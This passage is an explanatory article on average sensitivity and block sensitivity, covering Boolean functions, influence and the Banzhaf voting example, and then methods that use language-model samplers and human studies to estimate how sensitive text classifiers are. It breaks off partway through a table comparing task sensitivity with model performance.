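# Average sensitivity: measuring a classifier's robustness over the inputs it is likely to meet

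## What is average sensitivity?

Average sensitivity measures how easily a classifier's output changes when its input changes a little. To compute it, one takes inputs from a stated distribution, counts the small changes to each input that would alter the output, and averages the counts. The measure comes from theoretical computer science, where it applies to functions of bits, and machine-learning researchers have since adapted it to classifiers of text and images.

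A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers learn to do this from examples labelled with the right answer. The right answer for an input is its true label. This doesn't depend on what the classifier returns, so a scathing review is negative even if the classifier returns "positive".

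A classifier of film reviews will accept any string of characters, but nearly every string it receives will be a few sentences about a film. The data distribution gives the probability of each input occurring naturally in the task. Developers usually measure accuracy on a sample from this distribution that they kept out of training, so a good score is much stronger evidence that the classifier handles likely inputs well than that it handles strings nobody would write.

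A perturbation is a change to part of an input, such as a swapped word, or a small change to all of it, such as a slight shift in the brightness of every pixel. The altered input is called a neighbour of the original. Most perturbations don't cause errors, but people can search for the ones that do. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though its true label has not changed. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists stop signs misclassified as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases, and still describes defence against such inputs as an open challenge.

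The effect can be drastic even for simple classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction most worsened the model's predictions, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much. A shift no bigger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to a picture.

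Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers like these do well on natural data without having learned the concepts behind the labels, and that this shows in their failures at points with low probability under the data distribution. If the failures are at inputs that almost never occur, then averaging over likely inputs and searching for the worst input can lead to very different conclusions about the same classifier.

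### Counting flips in a function of bits

The original definition concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of *n* bits and return a single bit. Such a function is a classifier with two labels. The only perturbation is to flip one bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so every input has exactly *n* neighbours. Diakonikolas, Harsha and colleagues (2010), in *Bounding the Average Sensitivity and Noise Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, give the standard definitions. The sensitivity of a function *f* at an input *x* is the number of neighbours of *x* on which *f* returns a different output:

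*s*(*f*, *x*) = the number of positions *i* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with bit *i* flipped)

The average sensitivity of *f* is the mean of *s*(*f*, *x*) over all 2ⁿ inputs, weighted equally. Its maximum sensitivity is the largest value of *s*(*f*, *x*) at any input.

MAJORITY is a function small enough to work through by hand. It returns whichever value at least two of its three input bits have. This table lists its eight inputs and what happens to the output for each when one bit flips.

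| Input | Output | Flip bit 1 | Flip bit 2 | Flip bit 3 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | same | same | same | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | changes | changes | same | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | changes | same | changes | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | same | changes | changes | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | same | changes | changes | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | changes | same | changes | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | changes | changes | same | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | same | same | same | 0 |
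| Changes in total | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

At 000 and 111 the vote is unanimous, so no single flip changes the output. At each of the other six inputs the vote is two to one, so flipping either of the two majority bits changes the output, but flipping the third bit does not. Two inputs therefore have sensitivity 0 and six have sensitivity 2. The average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5 and the maximum is 2.

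PARITY returns 1 if the number of ones in the string is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any bit changes whether that number is odd or even, so the sensitivity is 3 at every input. The average and maximum are therefore both 3, the highest possible for a three-bit function. FIRST returns the first bit, so its output changes only when that bit is flipped, and its sensitivity is 1 at every input. A function that always returns the same answer has a sensitivity of 0.

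The average and maximum sensitivity are equal for PARITY and for FIRST, but they differ for AND, which returns 1 only on 111. Flipping any bit of 111 changes the output. One flip changes it at each of 011, 101 and 110, and no flip changes it at the other four inputs. The average sensitivity of AND is therefore (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75, which is lower than that of FIRST, while its maximum is 3, the same as that of PARITY.

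The average sensitivities of these functions differ more as the strings get longer. Bun's lecture notes *Influence and Stability* (2022) give an average sensitivity on *n* bits of *n* for PARITY, 1 for FIRST and roughly 0.8 times the square root of *n* for MAJORITY. With 101 bits, the values are 101 for PARITY, 1 for FIRST and about 8 for MAJORITY. It is sometimes more convenient to divide average sensitivity by *n*, which gives the chance that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a randomly chosen input changes the output. For three bits, this chance is 1/2 for MAJORITY, 1 for PARITY and 1/3 for FIRST.

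Many classifiers return a score rather than a yes or no, and counting the flips that change the score ignores how much each one changes it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, code the bits as −1 and +1, square the change in output from each flip, add up the squares and divide by four. For a function that outputs only −1 or +1, this gives the same result as counting. For a function that returns the mean of its *n* bits, it gives 1/*n*, because each flip changes the score by only 2/*n*.

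None of these counts distinguishes mistaken changes in output from correct ones. If flipping a bit also changes the true label, the classifier should change its output.

### Influence

The table can also be read down the columns. The influence of a bit is the chance that flipping it changes the output when the input is random. In MAJORITY, flipping bit 1 changes the output at the four of the eight inputs where the other two bits disagree, so its influence is 4/8, or 1/2. Bits 2 and 3 have the same influence by symmetry. In FIRST, the first bit has influence 1 and the others have influence 0. In PARITY, every bit has influence 1.

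The influences add up to the average sensitivity: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 for MAJORITY, 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 for FIRST, and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for PARITY. This holds for every Boolean function, because both calculations count the same changes. Adding up the twelve changes in the table by row and dividing by eight gives the average sensitivity. Adding them up by column and dividing each column's total by eight gives the three influences, which therefore have the same sum. Average sensitivity is also called total influence for this reason, and that is the usual term in the standard textbook on the subject, O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021).

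Influence began as a way to measure power in elections. If each bit is a vote between two candidates and the function is the voting rule, a voter's influence is the chance of casting the deciding vote. The geneticist Penrose introduced the idea in 1946, as O'Donnell recounts, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and used it to sue the Board of Nassau County in New York. The county's rule gave six voters weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three heaviest voters reach 58, but any one of them falls short even with the support of the other three (31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56). The rule is therefore three-bit MAJORITY on the heaviest voters, and the other three votes never affect the result. The heaviest voters have influence 1/2 each and the others have none, so the average sensitivity is again 1.5, although the function has six inputs.

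In 1976, Karpovsky proposed total influence, which had earlier been used to study voting power, as a measure of the computational complexity of a Boolean function.

### Why low average sensitivity goes with simple rules

A function with low average sensitivity is close to a combination of rules that each depend on only a few bits.

A parity check applies PARITY to a chosen subset of the bits. For example, it can test whether the number of ones among bits 2, 5 and 9 is odd. Hahn and Rofin note that every function of bits is a weighted sum of parity checks, if the outputs are coded as −1 and +1. Each function has exactly one such sum, though some functions need a great many checks.

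Blocks that check more bits are more sensitive, and so more fragile. A check on ten bits responds to ten different flips, compared with one for a check on a single bit.

Each check in the recipe gets a share equal to the square of its weight. For a function with two outputs, the shares add up to exactly 1, and the average sensitivity is the average size of the checks, each counted according to its share. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, calls this the "average degree" of the function. Three-bit MAJORITY, for example, has four checks with equal shares, one on each single bit and one on all three bits together, so its average sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, as in the table.

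If a function's average sensitivity is low, checks on many bits can hold only a small share of the total. For example, if the average sensitivity is 2, checks on more than 20 bits can hold at most a tenth of the total share, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 2. Dropping them leaves a sum of small rules that approximates the original function with little error. This is a strong restriction on a function of a thousand bits, but no restriction on a function of three bits. PARITY is the opposite extreme, because its recipe is a single check on all *n* bits. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) point out in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* that no combination of rules that each use fewer than *n* bits can approximate PARITY better than chance.

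Friedgut's junta theorem is an even stronger result. If a function's average sensitivity is at most *k*, then some function that reads only a limited number of the bits agrees with it on nearly all inputs. The limit depends on *k* and on how much disagreement one tolerates, but not on the length of the string. However, it grows exponentially with *k*, so for moderate *k* it may exceed the number of bits in the string.

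"Close" means close on average over all bit strings, so the simple approximation may still be badly wrong at particular inputs. Also, a function that is close to a simple one need not have low average sensitivity. MAJORITY on a long string is close to a sum of small checks, as O'Donnell notes, but its average sensitivity grows with the length of the string.

### Which inputs, and which neighbours?

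The Boolean definition weights every input equally and allows every bit to flip freely. Both choices are doubtful for real tasks.

Average sensitivity is a property of a function together with a distribution of inputs. Weighting all inputs equally means, in the voting picture, that every voter tosses a fair coin. O'Donnell calls this assumption "somewhat unrealistic" and defends it as a fair basis for comparing rules when one knows nothing else. Minzer also describes a version in which each bit is 1 with some other probability. A bit decides three-bit MAJORITY only when the other two disagree. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, this happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the average sensitivity drops from 1.5 to 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. PARITY's average sensitivity stays at 3 whatever the probability, and MAJORITY's maximum sensitivity stays at 2.

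Flipping bits freely becomes a problem when the bits depend on one another. Suppose the three bits always agree, so that only 000 and 111 occur, each half of the time. MAJORITY, FIRST and PARITY all return 0 on 000 and 1 on 111, yet their average sensitivities over this distribution are 0, 1 and 3. The differences come entirely from neighbours such as 100 and 011, which never occur. If we counted only neighbours that can occur, all three functions would have average sensitivity 0.

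Language is much closer to this second case than to coin tosses, since each word constrains the others. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a review that praises "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Replacing the first adjective with "boring" produces a neighbour in the Boolean sense, but hardly anyone would call a film boring, witty and seductive. They argue that a function's behaviour on such strings may not affect how hard the function is to represent accurately on average. They therefore consider only inputs and neighbours that are typical of the task, and use a language model to generate the neighbours. Their aim was to explain why some tasks are harder to learn than others, so their argument does not automatically apply to whether a classifier is safe to rely on.

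The size of the permitted change is also open to choice. A related measure, noise sensitivity, flips every bit independently with some small probability, so several can change at once. For three-bit MAJORITY and a flip probability of 1%, the output changes just under 1.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the flip probability times the average sensitivity. This approximation holds when flips are rare but not when they are frequent. Text and images have no unit as obvious as the bit. A neighbour might differ in a word or a whole phrase, in one patch of an image or slightly in every pixel. Anyone reporting an average sensitivity for a real classifier has to choose which inputs to average over and which neighbours to allow, and either choice can change the number a great deal.

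## How can changes to a text be kept within the data distribution?

A simple way to test whether a word matters to a text classifier is to delete it and see if the output changes, but deletion usually leaves text that nobody would write. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes an imaginary classifier of film reviews that labels anything ungrammatical as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting either "masterpiece" or "a" makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes the output. By this test, nearly every word in a positive review is important and hardly any word in a negative review is, whatever the words mean.

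Replacing a word with a random one also usually takes the text outside the data distribution, because most words don't fit the surrounding text. For example, "classic" or "failure" can complete "It's a", but "the" or "quickly" can't.

Like Hahn and colleagues, Harbecke and Alt make distribution-respecting perturbations by filling the gap with a language model, a program trained to predict words from their context. The model proposes each word with roughly its probability of appearing there, so the altered text should be one that somebody might have written.

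Deleting a word and redrawing it can give very different results. Harbecke and Alt scored each word by how far the predicted probability of the true label fell without it, first by deleting the word and then by averaging over a language model's substitutes. Their classifiers were versions of the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned (trained further) for each task. Within a sentence, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.60 when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The grammar task is a special case because its natural inputs include ungrammatical sentences such as "many evidence was provided". A language model that writes only good English will rarely produce such sentences, so its substitutes don't follow that task's distribution.

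### Variance in place of flips

A bit has only one other value, but a word has thousands of possible replacements, so it isn't obvious what "flipping" a word would mean. Hahn and colleagues start from the standard generalisation to larger alphabets, which redraws a symbol at random and measures how much the output varies:

*s*(*f*, *x*) = the sum over positions *i* of Var(*f*(*X*)), where *X* agrees with *x* everywhere except possibly at *i*

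Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a film review, the output *f* ranges from −1 (certainly negative) to +1 (certainly positive).

With fair bits and outputs of −1 and +1, this formula gives the original count of bits whose flip changes the output. If flipping bit *i* would change the output, redrawing that bit gives an output of −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If flipping the bit would change nothing, the variance is 0. The variances therefore add up to the count. For three-bit MAJORITY at 001, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, as in the earlier table.

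This version still assumes that the symbols are independent and equally likely. Hahn and colleagues drop that assumption by taking the variance under the data distribution, and they allow several positions to change together. For a set of positions *P*, they define the subset sensitivity:

*s*(*f*, *x*, *P*) = Var(*f*(*X*)), where *X* comes from the data distribution, given that it agrees with *x* at every position outside *P*

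One holds the rest of the text fixed, resamples the words at the chosen positions according to their probabilities in that context, and computes the variance of the classifier's output.

In the previous section's example, the three bits always agree, so redrawing a single bit gives its original value. Every single-bit subset therefore now has a sensitivity of 0.

For a classifier that returns only −1 or +1, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of redraws that the classifier labels −1. The variance is 1 when *p* is one half, 0.36 when *p* is 10% and about 0.04 when *p* is 1%. An improbable substitute that changes the label therefore adds little to the variance, even though an attacker searching for errors would need only one such word.

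The formula does not use the original word. Suppose 99% of the words that could fill a gap make a review negative, and the reviewer happened to use one of the others. Nearly every redraw would then change the label, yet the subset sensitivity is about 0.04. Harbecke and Alt note that their own measure, the standard deviation of the output when a language model redraws one word, also leaves out the original word. Both measures describe a position in its context, so neither is a good guide to how fragile one particular prediction is. Averaged over inputs from the data distribution, however, the chance that redrawing a fixed subset changes the label of a two-label classifier is exactly half the average variance.

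### Redrawing whole phrases

Redrawing one word at a time can miss changes that matter. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", any two of the adjectives make it very likely that the third is complimentary too, so getting a natural negative review requires replacing all three together. Similarly, redrawing one of the three bits that always agree does nothing, but redrawing all three together gives 000 or 111 with equal probability, which changes the output of each of the three functions half the time.

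Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the text into non-overlapping groups of positions, add up the subset sensitivities of the groups, and choose the division with the largest total. This is their version of block sensitivity:

*bs*(*f*, *x*) = the maximum of *s*(*f*, *x*, *P*₁) + … + *s*(*f*, *x*, *P*ₖ) over all ways of dividing the positions into groups *P*₁, …, *P*ₖ

Block sensitivity is never lower than the sum over single positions, because one permitted division puts each position in its own group. It can be higher, as with MAJORITY on three fair bits. Changing any single bit of 000 leaves the output the same, but redrawing all three gives each output half the time, so the block sensitivity at 000 is 1 rather than 0. The same is true at 111. At the other six inputs, the single bits give 2, and no other division gives more. The average block sensitivity of MAJORITY is therefore (2 ×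 1 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.75, compared with an average sensitivity of 1.5.

Block sensitivity in theoretical computer science is defined without probabilities. *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions* (2026) defines a block as sensitive if flipping every bit in it changes the output. The block sensitivity at an input is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks, and the function's block sensitivity is the largest value at any input. AND on three bits has a classical block sensitivity of 1 at 000, because flipping all three bits gives 111. In the version by Hahn and colleagues, redrawing all three bits gives 111 only one time in eight, so the value is 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.44. For AND on twenty bits, the classical value at the all-zero input is still 1, while the probabilistic value is about four millionths.

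To get a single number for a task, Hahn and colleagues average over inputs:

average block sensitivity = the mean of *bs*(*f*, *x*) over inputs *x* from the data distribution

The data distribution determines both the choice of inputs and the choice of neighbours. The formula still takes a maximum over ways of dividing up a text, but it doesn't require searching for the most damaging replacement.

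Block sensitivity also depends less on how a text is divided into units than a word-by-word sum does. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split the same sentence differently. Splitting it more finely can't lower the block sensitivity, because the smaller pieces can always be grouped back into the original words.

### Two film reviews

Hahn and colleagues illustrate subset sensitivity with two sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a collection of film-review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. A language model generated ten substitutes for one word in each, and RoBERTa scored the resulting sentences.

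In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the word to redraw was "gorgeous". The substitutes included "brilliant", "cute", "stylish", "charming" and "shocking". All ten versions scored +1, so the estimated subset sensitivity is 0.

In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the word was "funny". The context allows both praise and criticism here, and the scores covered the whole range:

| Word drawn in place of "funny" | Times drawn | Score | Squared distance from the mean, added over draws |
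|---|---|---|---|
| bleak | 1 | −1 | 1.47 |
| small | 1 | −1 | 1.47 |
| accurate | 2 | −0.2 | 0.34 |
| sexy | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| true | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| beautiful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| funny | 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| honest | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Total | 10 | mean 0.213 | 5.70 |

The variance is 5.70/10 = 0.57. Hahn and colleagues give 0.58, probably because the listed scores are rounded. Ten draws give only a rough estimate, since dropping "bleak" and "small" would lower the variance to 0.25.

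These figures are for one word. For the whole sentence, Hahn and colleagues estimate a block sensitivity of 0.93 for the "gorgeous" review and 1.88 for the "painfully funny" one. They found only one sensitive subset in the "gorgeous" review, and their example of changing it, "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", keeps only "a" and "movie" from the original. The other review has three sensitive subsets that don't overlap: "funny" (replaced in "a painfully bleak ode to bad behavior"), the last word ("a painfully funny ode to bad movies"), and the words on either side of "funny" ("Not a funny story, just bad behavior").

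### The estimation procedure

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of English film reviews or has a true label for every altered sentence, so Hahn and colleagues use a trained model to estimate each.

Hahn and colleagues use XLNet for the probabilities and u-PMLM as a check. Most language models that generate text predict each word only from the words before it, which makes them unsuitable for filling a gap in the middle of a sentence. XLNet and u-PMLM can predict words in any order, so they can use the context on both sides. Hahn and colleagues use RoBERTa for the labels on most tasks, because its accuracy was close to or above the estimated human level on the harder ones.

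The procedure for a single-sentence task such as SST-2 runs as follows:

1. Take a sentence of *n* tokens from the data that the developers kept out of training.
2. List the subsets of positions to try. These are all runs of one to eight adjacent tokens, plus all combinations of seven roughly equal pieces of the sentence.
3. For each subset, draw ten replacements from XLNet or u-PMLM, each with the same number of tokens as the original. Leave the rest of the sentence alone.
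4. Score the ten altered sentences with RoBERTa, from −1 to +1, and compute the variance.
5. Find the non-overlapping subsets whose variances have the largest sum. That sum is the estimated block sensitivity of the sentence.
6. Repeat for at least 150 sentences and take the mean.

For tasks with more than two labels, the classifier returns one score per label. Hahn and colleagues compute each subset's variance separately for every label and keep the largest.

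A sentence of *n* tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a billion for 30 tokens. Step 2 is a shortcut that keeps at most 8*n* + 256 of them, or 496 for the same sentence. At ten replacements per subset, that still leaves nearly 5,000 altered sentences to generate and score for one original.

Leaving out subsets can only lower the maximum. To measure the effect, Hahn and colleagues took 20 SST-2 sentences of 8 to 11 words, short enough to try every subset. The average block sensitivity was 1.59 with all subsets (up to 2,048 per sentence) and 1.35 with the shortcut (up to 216), a drop of 15%. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95, so the shortcut barely changed which sentences ranked as more sensitive. Using only single words, at most 11 subsets per sentence, still gave a correlation of 0.81 with the full calculation. These correlations support using the shortcut to rank short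 reviews, but they are weaker evidence for longer texts, since a run of eight tokens covers most of an eleven-word sentence and only a small part of a paragraph.

The small number of samples can instead make the estimate too high, because step 5 picks the subsets with the largest variances, and some of those variances will be large by chance. Drawing new replacements for the chosen subsets and recomputing their variances would remove this bias.

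Hahn and colleagues also compared two samplers, XLNet and u-PMLM. Across the 15 language tasks they surveyed, the average block sensitivities from the two had a correlation of 0.87. For tasks with short inputs, they fine-tuned XLNet on the task's own training texts so that it would generate, for example, film reviews for a film-review task. Fine-tuning raised the estimates slightly.

Step 3 can't add or remove tokens, so the neighbours of "a film worth seeing" don't include "a film not worth seeing", which is the most natural way to reverse its meaning.

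Hahn and colleagues used RoBERTa in step 4 as a stand-in for the true label because they wanted to measure task sensitivity, which is how readily the true label changes. To measure another classifier's model sensitivity, which is how readily its own output changes, one would use that classifier in step 4 instead.

A weak classifier is a poor stand-in. Hahn and colleagues repeated the calculation with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, with no pretraining on large amounts of text. Its sensitivities correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.36 on SST-2 sentences it labelled correctly, but at only 0.15 on those it got wrong, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. On RTE, a harder task where the BiLSTM did no better than guessing, its sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input.

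### Checking the estimates against people

In Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), each input consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In one example, the premise is that Steve Jobs resigned after "other Apple executives" attacked him, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Changing "Apple" to "Google" in the hypothesis reverses the answer, as does removing "Apple" from the premise. The estimation procedure found five sensitive subsets in this input.

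Hahn and colleagues found RTE much more sensitive than SST-2. But if the language model's samples were odd enough, RoBERTa might have been mislabelling them, and the high value would reflect RoBERTa's brittleness rather than the task. They ran two studies with human participants to check this.

The first study tested the labels. Hahn and colleagues took 60 inputs from SST-2 and 30 from RTE, with the subsets selected in step 5, and collected six XLNet samples for each subset. Two or three people labelled each altered text, and could also answer that it "makes no sense". For SST-2, Hahn and colleagues ran the study both with and without fine-tuning XLNet on film reviews.

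| | SST-2, XLNet not fine-tuned | SST-2, XLNet fine-tuned | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Makes no sense" responses | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| RoBERTa agrees with the most common human label | 80% | 85% | 72% |
| A single annotator agrees with the most common human label | 87% | 92% | 79% |
| Correlation between block sensitivities from RoBERTa's labels and from human labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In all three cases, RoBERTa agreed with the most common human label seven percentage points less often than a single annotator did. The human labels gave somewhat lower sensitivities for RTE than RoBERTa did, but the large difference between RTE and SST-2 remained, so RoBERTa's mistakes don't explain it.

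Between 11% and 18% of the responses were "makes no sense", which is a problem for the claim that the neighbours stay within the data distribution. The true share of samples outside the distribution could be higher, since a sentence can make sense without being something a film critic would write. But people saw only the subsets with the most variable outputs, where strange samples may be more common. Fine-tuning on the task's own texts clearly helps keep samples within the distribution.

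A small share of bad samples can affect the result. If nine of ten altered sentences score +1 and the tenth, which is garbled, scores −1, the variance is 0.36. Without the garbled sentence, it would be 0.

Harbecke and Alt's results include a likely case of this. One SST-2 review reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and they had BERT, another language model, sample 100 replacements for "forced". With "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful", RoBERTa gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the review was positive, although most readers would presumably still count "thoroughly condescending" as a complaint. With "cold" or "old", it gave an equally high probability that the review was negative. The substitutes are grammatical, but few critics would call a film both wonderful and thoroughly condescending. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce correct sentences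 that don't make sense for the task. Here the variance is large because RoBERTa handles odd combinations badly, and a procedure that treats RoBERTa's output as the true label would record that variance as a property of the task.

The correlations in the table can't rule out errors of this kind in the sampling, because RoBERTa and the human annotators labelled the same sentences. In their second study, Hahn and colleagues asked 30 people to rewrite inputs so that the label would change, instead of using the models' samples and subsets. Each person worked on 30 inputs from one of the two tasks. They replaced words wherever they liked, then looked for more changes that didn't overlap with the earlier ones, and received a bonus for each additional change. For RTE, they could change only the premise.

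People found roughly 50% more places to change in RTE inputs than in SST-2 inputs. Within each task, they also found more in inputs with higher estimated sensitivity, but only about 6% more for each extra unit, according to the coefficient that Hahn and colleagues report. Both differences were statistically significant, while input length made no detectable difference.

The participants looked for places where some replacement would reverse the label, however unlikely that replacement was. This is closer to the classical definition of block sensitivity, so a close match would have been surprising. The study supports the ordering of the two tasks and, more weakly, the ordering of inputs, but it can't confirm the numerical values.

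### Newer samplers and estimators

Many later methods fill gaps with masked language models such as BERT, which learn to predict hidden words from the visible ones. This works fairly well for a single word but is less suitable for a phrase, because these models predict all the hidden words at once, as if they were independent given the visible ones. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that this assumption clearly fails for language. If the two missing words could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent draws will sometimes produce "New Angeles".

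Subset sensitivity assumes that all the conditional probabilities come from one data distribution, but a masked language model's predictions may not be consistent with any single distribution. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that such a model supplies far more conditional probabilities than are needed to determine a distribution over texts, so they can contradict one another.

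*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example with two-word sentences in which each word is "y" or "n". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "y", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "y" when the second is "y". The sentence "y y" then has probability 0.81. But suppose the same model also gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "y", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "y" when the first is "y". Calculated this way, "y y" has probability 0.01. No single distribution fits both results, so a variance computed from such a model doesn't describe any one distribution.

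Diffusion language models are the most obvious current replacement for XLNet. They start from a text with hidden positions and fill these in over several steps, in any order, using each new word as context for the rest. According to *From Interface to Inference* (2026), open models of this kind now have up to 100 billion parameters.

*DUEL* (2026) shows that a single trained model defines a family of distributions over text, one for each rule about which positions to reveal next, so choosing a model doesn't settle which distribution one is sampling from. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about filling gaps and proposes looking for a decoding method that allows exact sampling and scoring. Anyone who estimates sensitivity with such a model should report the decoding rule along with the model's name, since a different rule could give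 a different result.

*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the computation needed by testing only single words. It chooses which word to test next with a bandit algorithm, which concentrates trials on the options that have given the best results so far. A masked language model replaces the chosen word ten times, and the program counts how often the classifier's label changes. The classifiers tested include GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

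These scores differ from average sensitivity as Hahn and colleagues define it. The program discards draws that return the original word, although a natural redraw often returns it, as happened twice with "funny" in the example above. The score for a word also includes the sentence where replacements changed the label most often, and any result above zero then counts as 1. One susceptible sentence can therefore give a word a high score, so the measure is closer to a maximum than to an average.

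Pandey and colleagues tried their method on about 35,000 test sentences derived from tweets about airlines. As expected, the place name "Newark" (0.04) and the first name "Jeremy" (0.09) scored low, while "exceptional" (0.62) and "creepy" (0.76) scored higher. But a Twitter username scored 0.93, even though it should have no bearing on whether a tweet is a complaint.

Large language models can also supply the labels instead of RoBERTa. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports that researchers who edit texts to reverse their labels increasingly use the same large model to write the edits and to check whether the label has changed, because its accuracy rivals that of fine-tuned classifiers like RoBERTa. Using different models for the two tasks would be safer for estimating sensitivity, because a model that misclassifies a kind of sentence may also write bad examples of it, and the error wouldn't be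 visible in the variance.

If the classifier under test is itself a large language model, its answers to the same input can also vary by chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) proposes Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis to measure how outputs depend on each input token despite this randomness. In the variance formula of Hahn and colleagues, chance variation would give a positive value even to subsets that have no effect on the answer. A rough correction is to run the unaltered input several times as well and subtract the variance of those answers.

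## Does low sensitivity mean that a classifier is robust?

A classifier with low average sensitivity rarely changes its output when its input changes slightly. This is good only when the correct label stays the same. Replacing "funny" with "bleak" can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a classifier that still returns "positive" is then wrong. Model sensitivity (how readily the output changes) is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with task sensitivity (how readily the true label changes).

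### Four cases

Take an original input and an altered version of it. The true label either changes or stays the same, and so does the prediction. If there are only two labels and the classifier is right about the original, there are four cases:

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Right | Wrong (excessive sensitivity) |
| True label changes | Wrong (excessive invariance) | Right |

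Model sensitivity counts everything in the right-hand column, and task sensitivity counts everything in the bottom row. Neither measure separates the correct cells from the incorrect ones.

Suppose someone takes 100 positive film reviews and alters each of them once, and 20 of the altered reviews are negative. Here are four invented classifiers, all of which get the 100 originals right:

| Classifier | Predictions changed where the true label changes (20 pairs) | Predictions changed where it stays the same (80 pairs) | Total changes | Pairs with both reviews right |
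|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always "positive") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Brittle | 18 | 22 | 40 | 76 |
| Misdirected | 5 | 15 | 20 | 70 |

The constant classifier has the lowest possible sensitivity, although it ignores its input. It gets more pairs right than the brittle classifier, but only because most of these alterations don't change the true label. The misdirected classifier has the same sensitivity as the perfect one but gets the fewest pairs right.

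If *a* is the number of mistaken changes and *b* the number of missed ones, the classifier gets *a* + *b* pairs wrong, and its total number of changes differs from the true number by *a* − *b*. A gap between model sensitivity and task sensitivity therefore means that the classifier makes at least that many errors. The brittle classifier, for example, has a gap of 20 and makes 24 errors. If there is no gap, we know only that the two kinds of error are equally common. The misdirected classifier has no gap but makes 15 errors of each kind.

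A classifier can change its prediction on exactly the right pairs and still not be robust. One that always returned the opposite of the true label would change its output on the right 20 pairs but get all 200 reviews wrong. With three or more labels, a prediction can also change when it should but to the wrong label. Robustness to a perturbation therefore has to mean predicting the true label for both members of the pair.

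To establish that, an evaluator needs the true labels of the altered inputs, the accuracy on the originals, and a separate error rate for each row of the table. The brittle classifier changes its answer in 27.5% of the pairs where it shouldn't and fails to change it in 10% of those where it should. For the constant classifier, the rates are 0% and 100%. The true labels are usually the most expensive of these to get, because people have to supply them.

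Low sensitivity does give some protection when the right answer can't change, as when a bit gets corrupted in transmission and the correct output is still the one for the original message. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, give a simple bound for this case. If a classifier errs on a share ε of clean inputs, and every bit then flips independently with probability *p*, its error rate on the corrupted inputs is at most

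ε + *p* × average sensitivity

If a classifier has a 2% error rate on clean inputs and an average sensitivity of 3, and each flip has a 1% chance of occurring, its error rate after the flips is at most 5%. The bound includes the error rate on clean inputs as a separate term, so it is still high for a constant classifier that is often wrong, even though that classifier has zero sensitivity.

### Some tasks need sensitive classifiers

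Tasks differ a lot in how readily their true labels change. For 15 language tasks, Hahn and colleagues estimated average block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate words or phrases whose replacement would change the label. It was low for simple text classification, such as judging film or customer reviews, where most inputs scored below three. The highest averages were for three tasks that require some reasoning: RTE (whether a hypothesis follows from a premise), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and WSC (which noun a pronoun refers to).

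They then compared these averages with how well three models did on each task. They measured success by the fraction by which a model reduced errors compared with always guessing the most common label.

| Model | Correlation between task sensitivity and errors removed |
|---|---|
| Bag of embeddings (averages a vector for each word, then classifies the average) | −0.71 |
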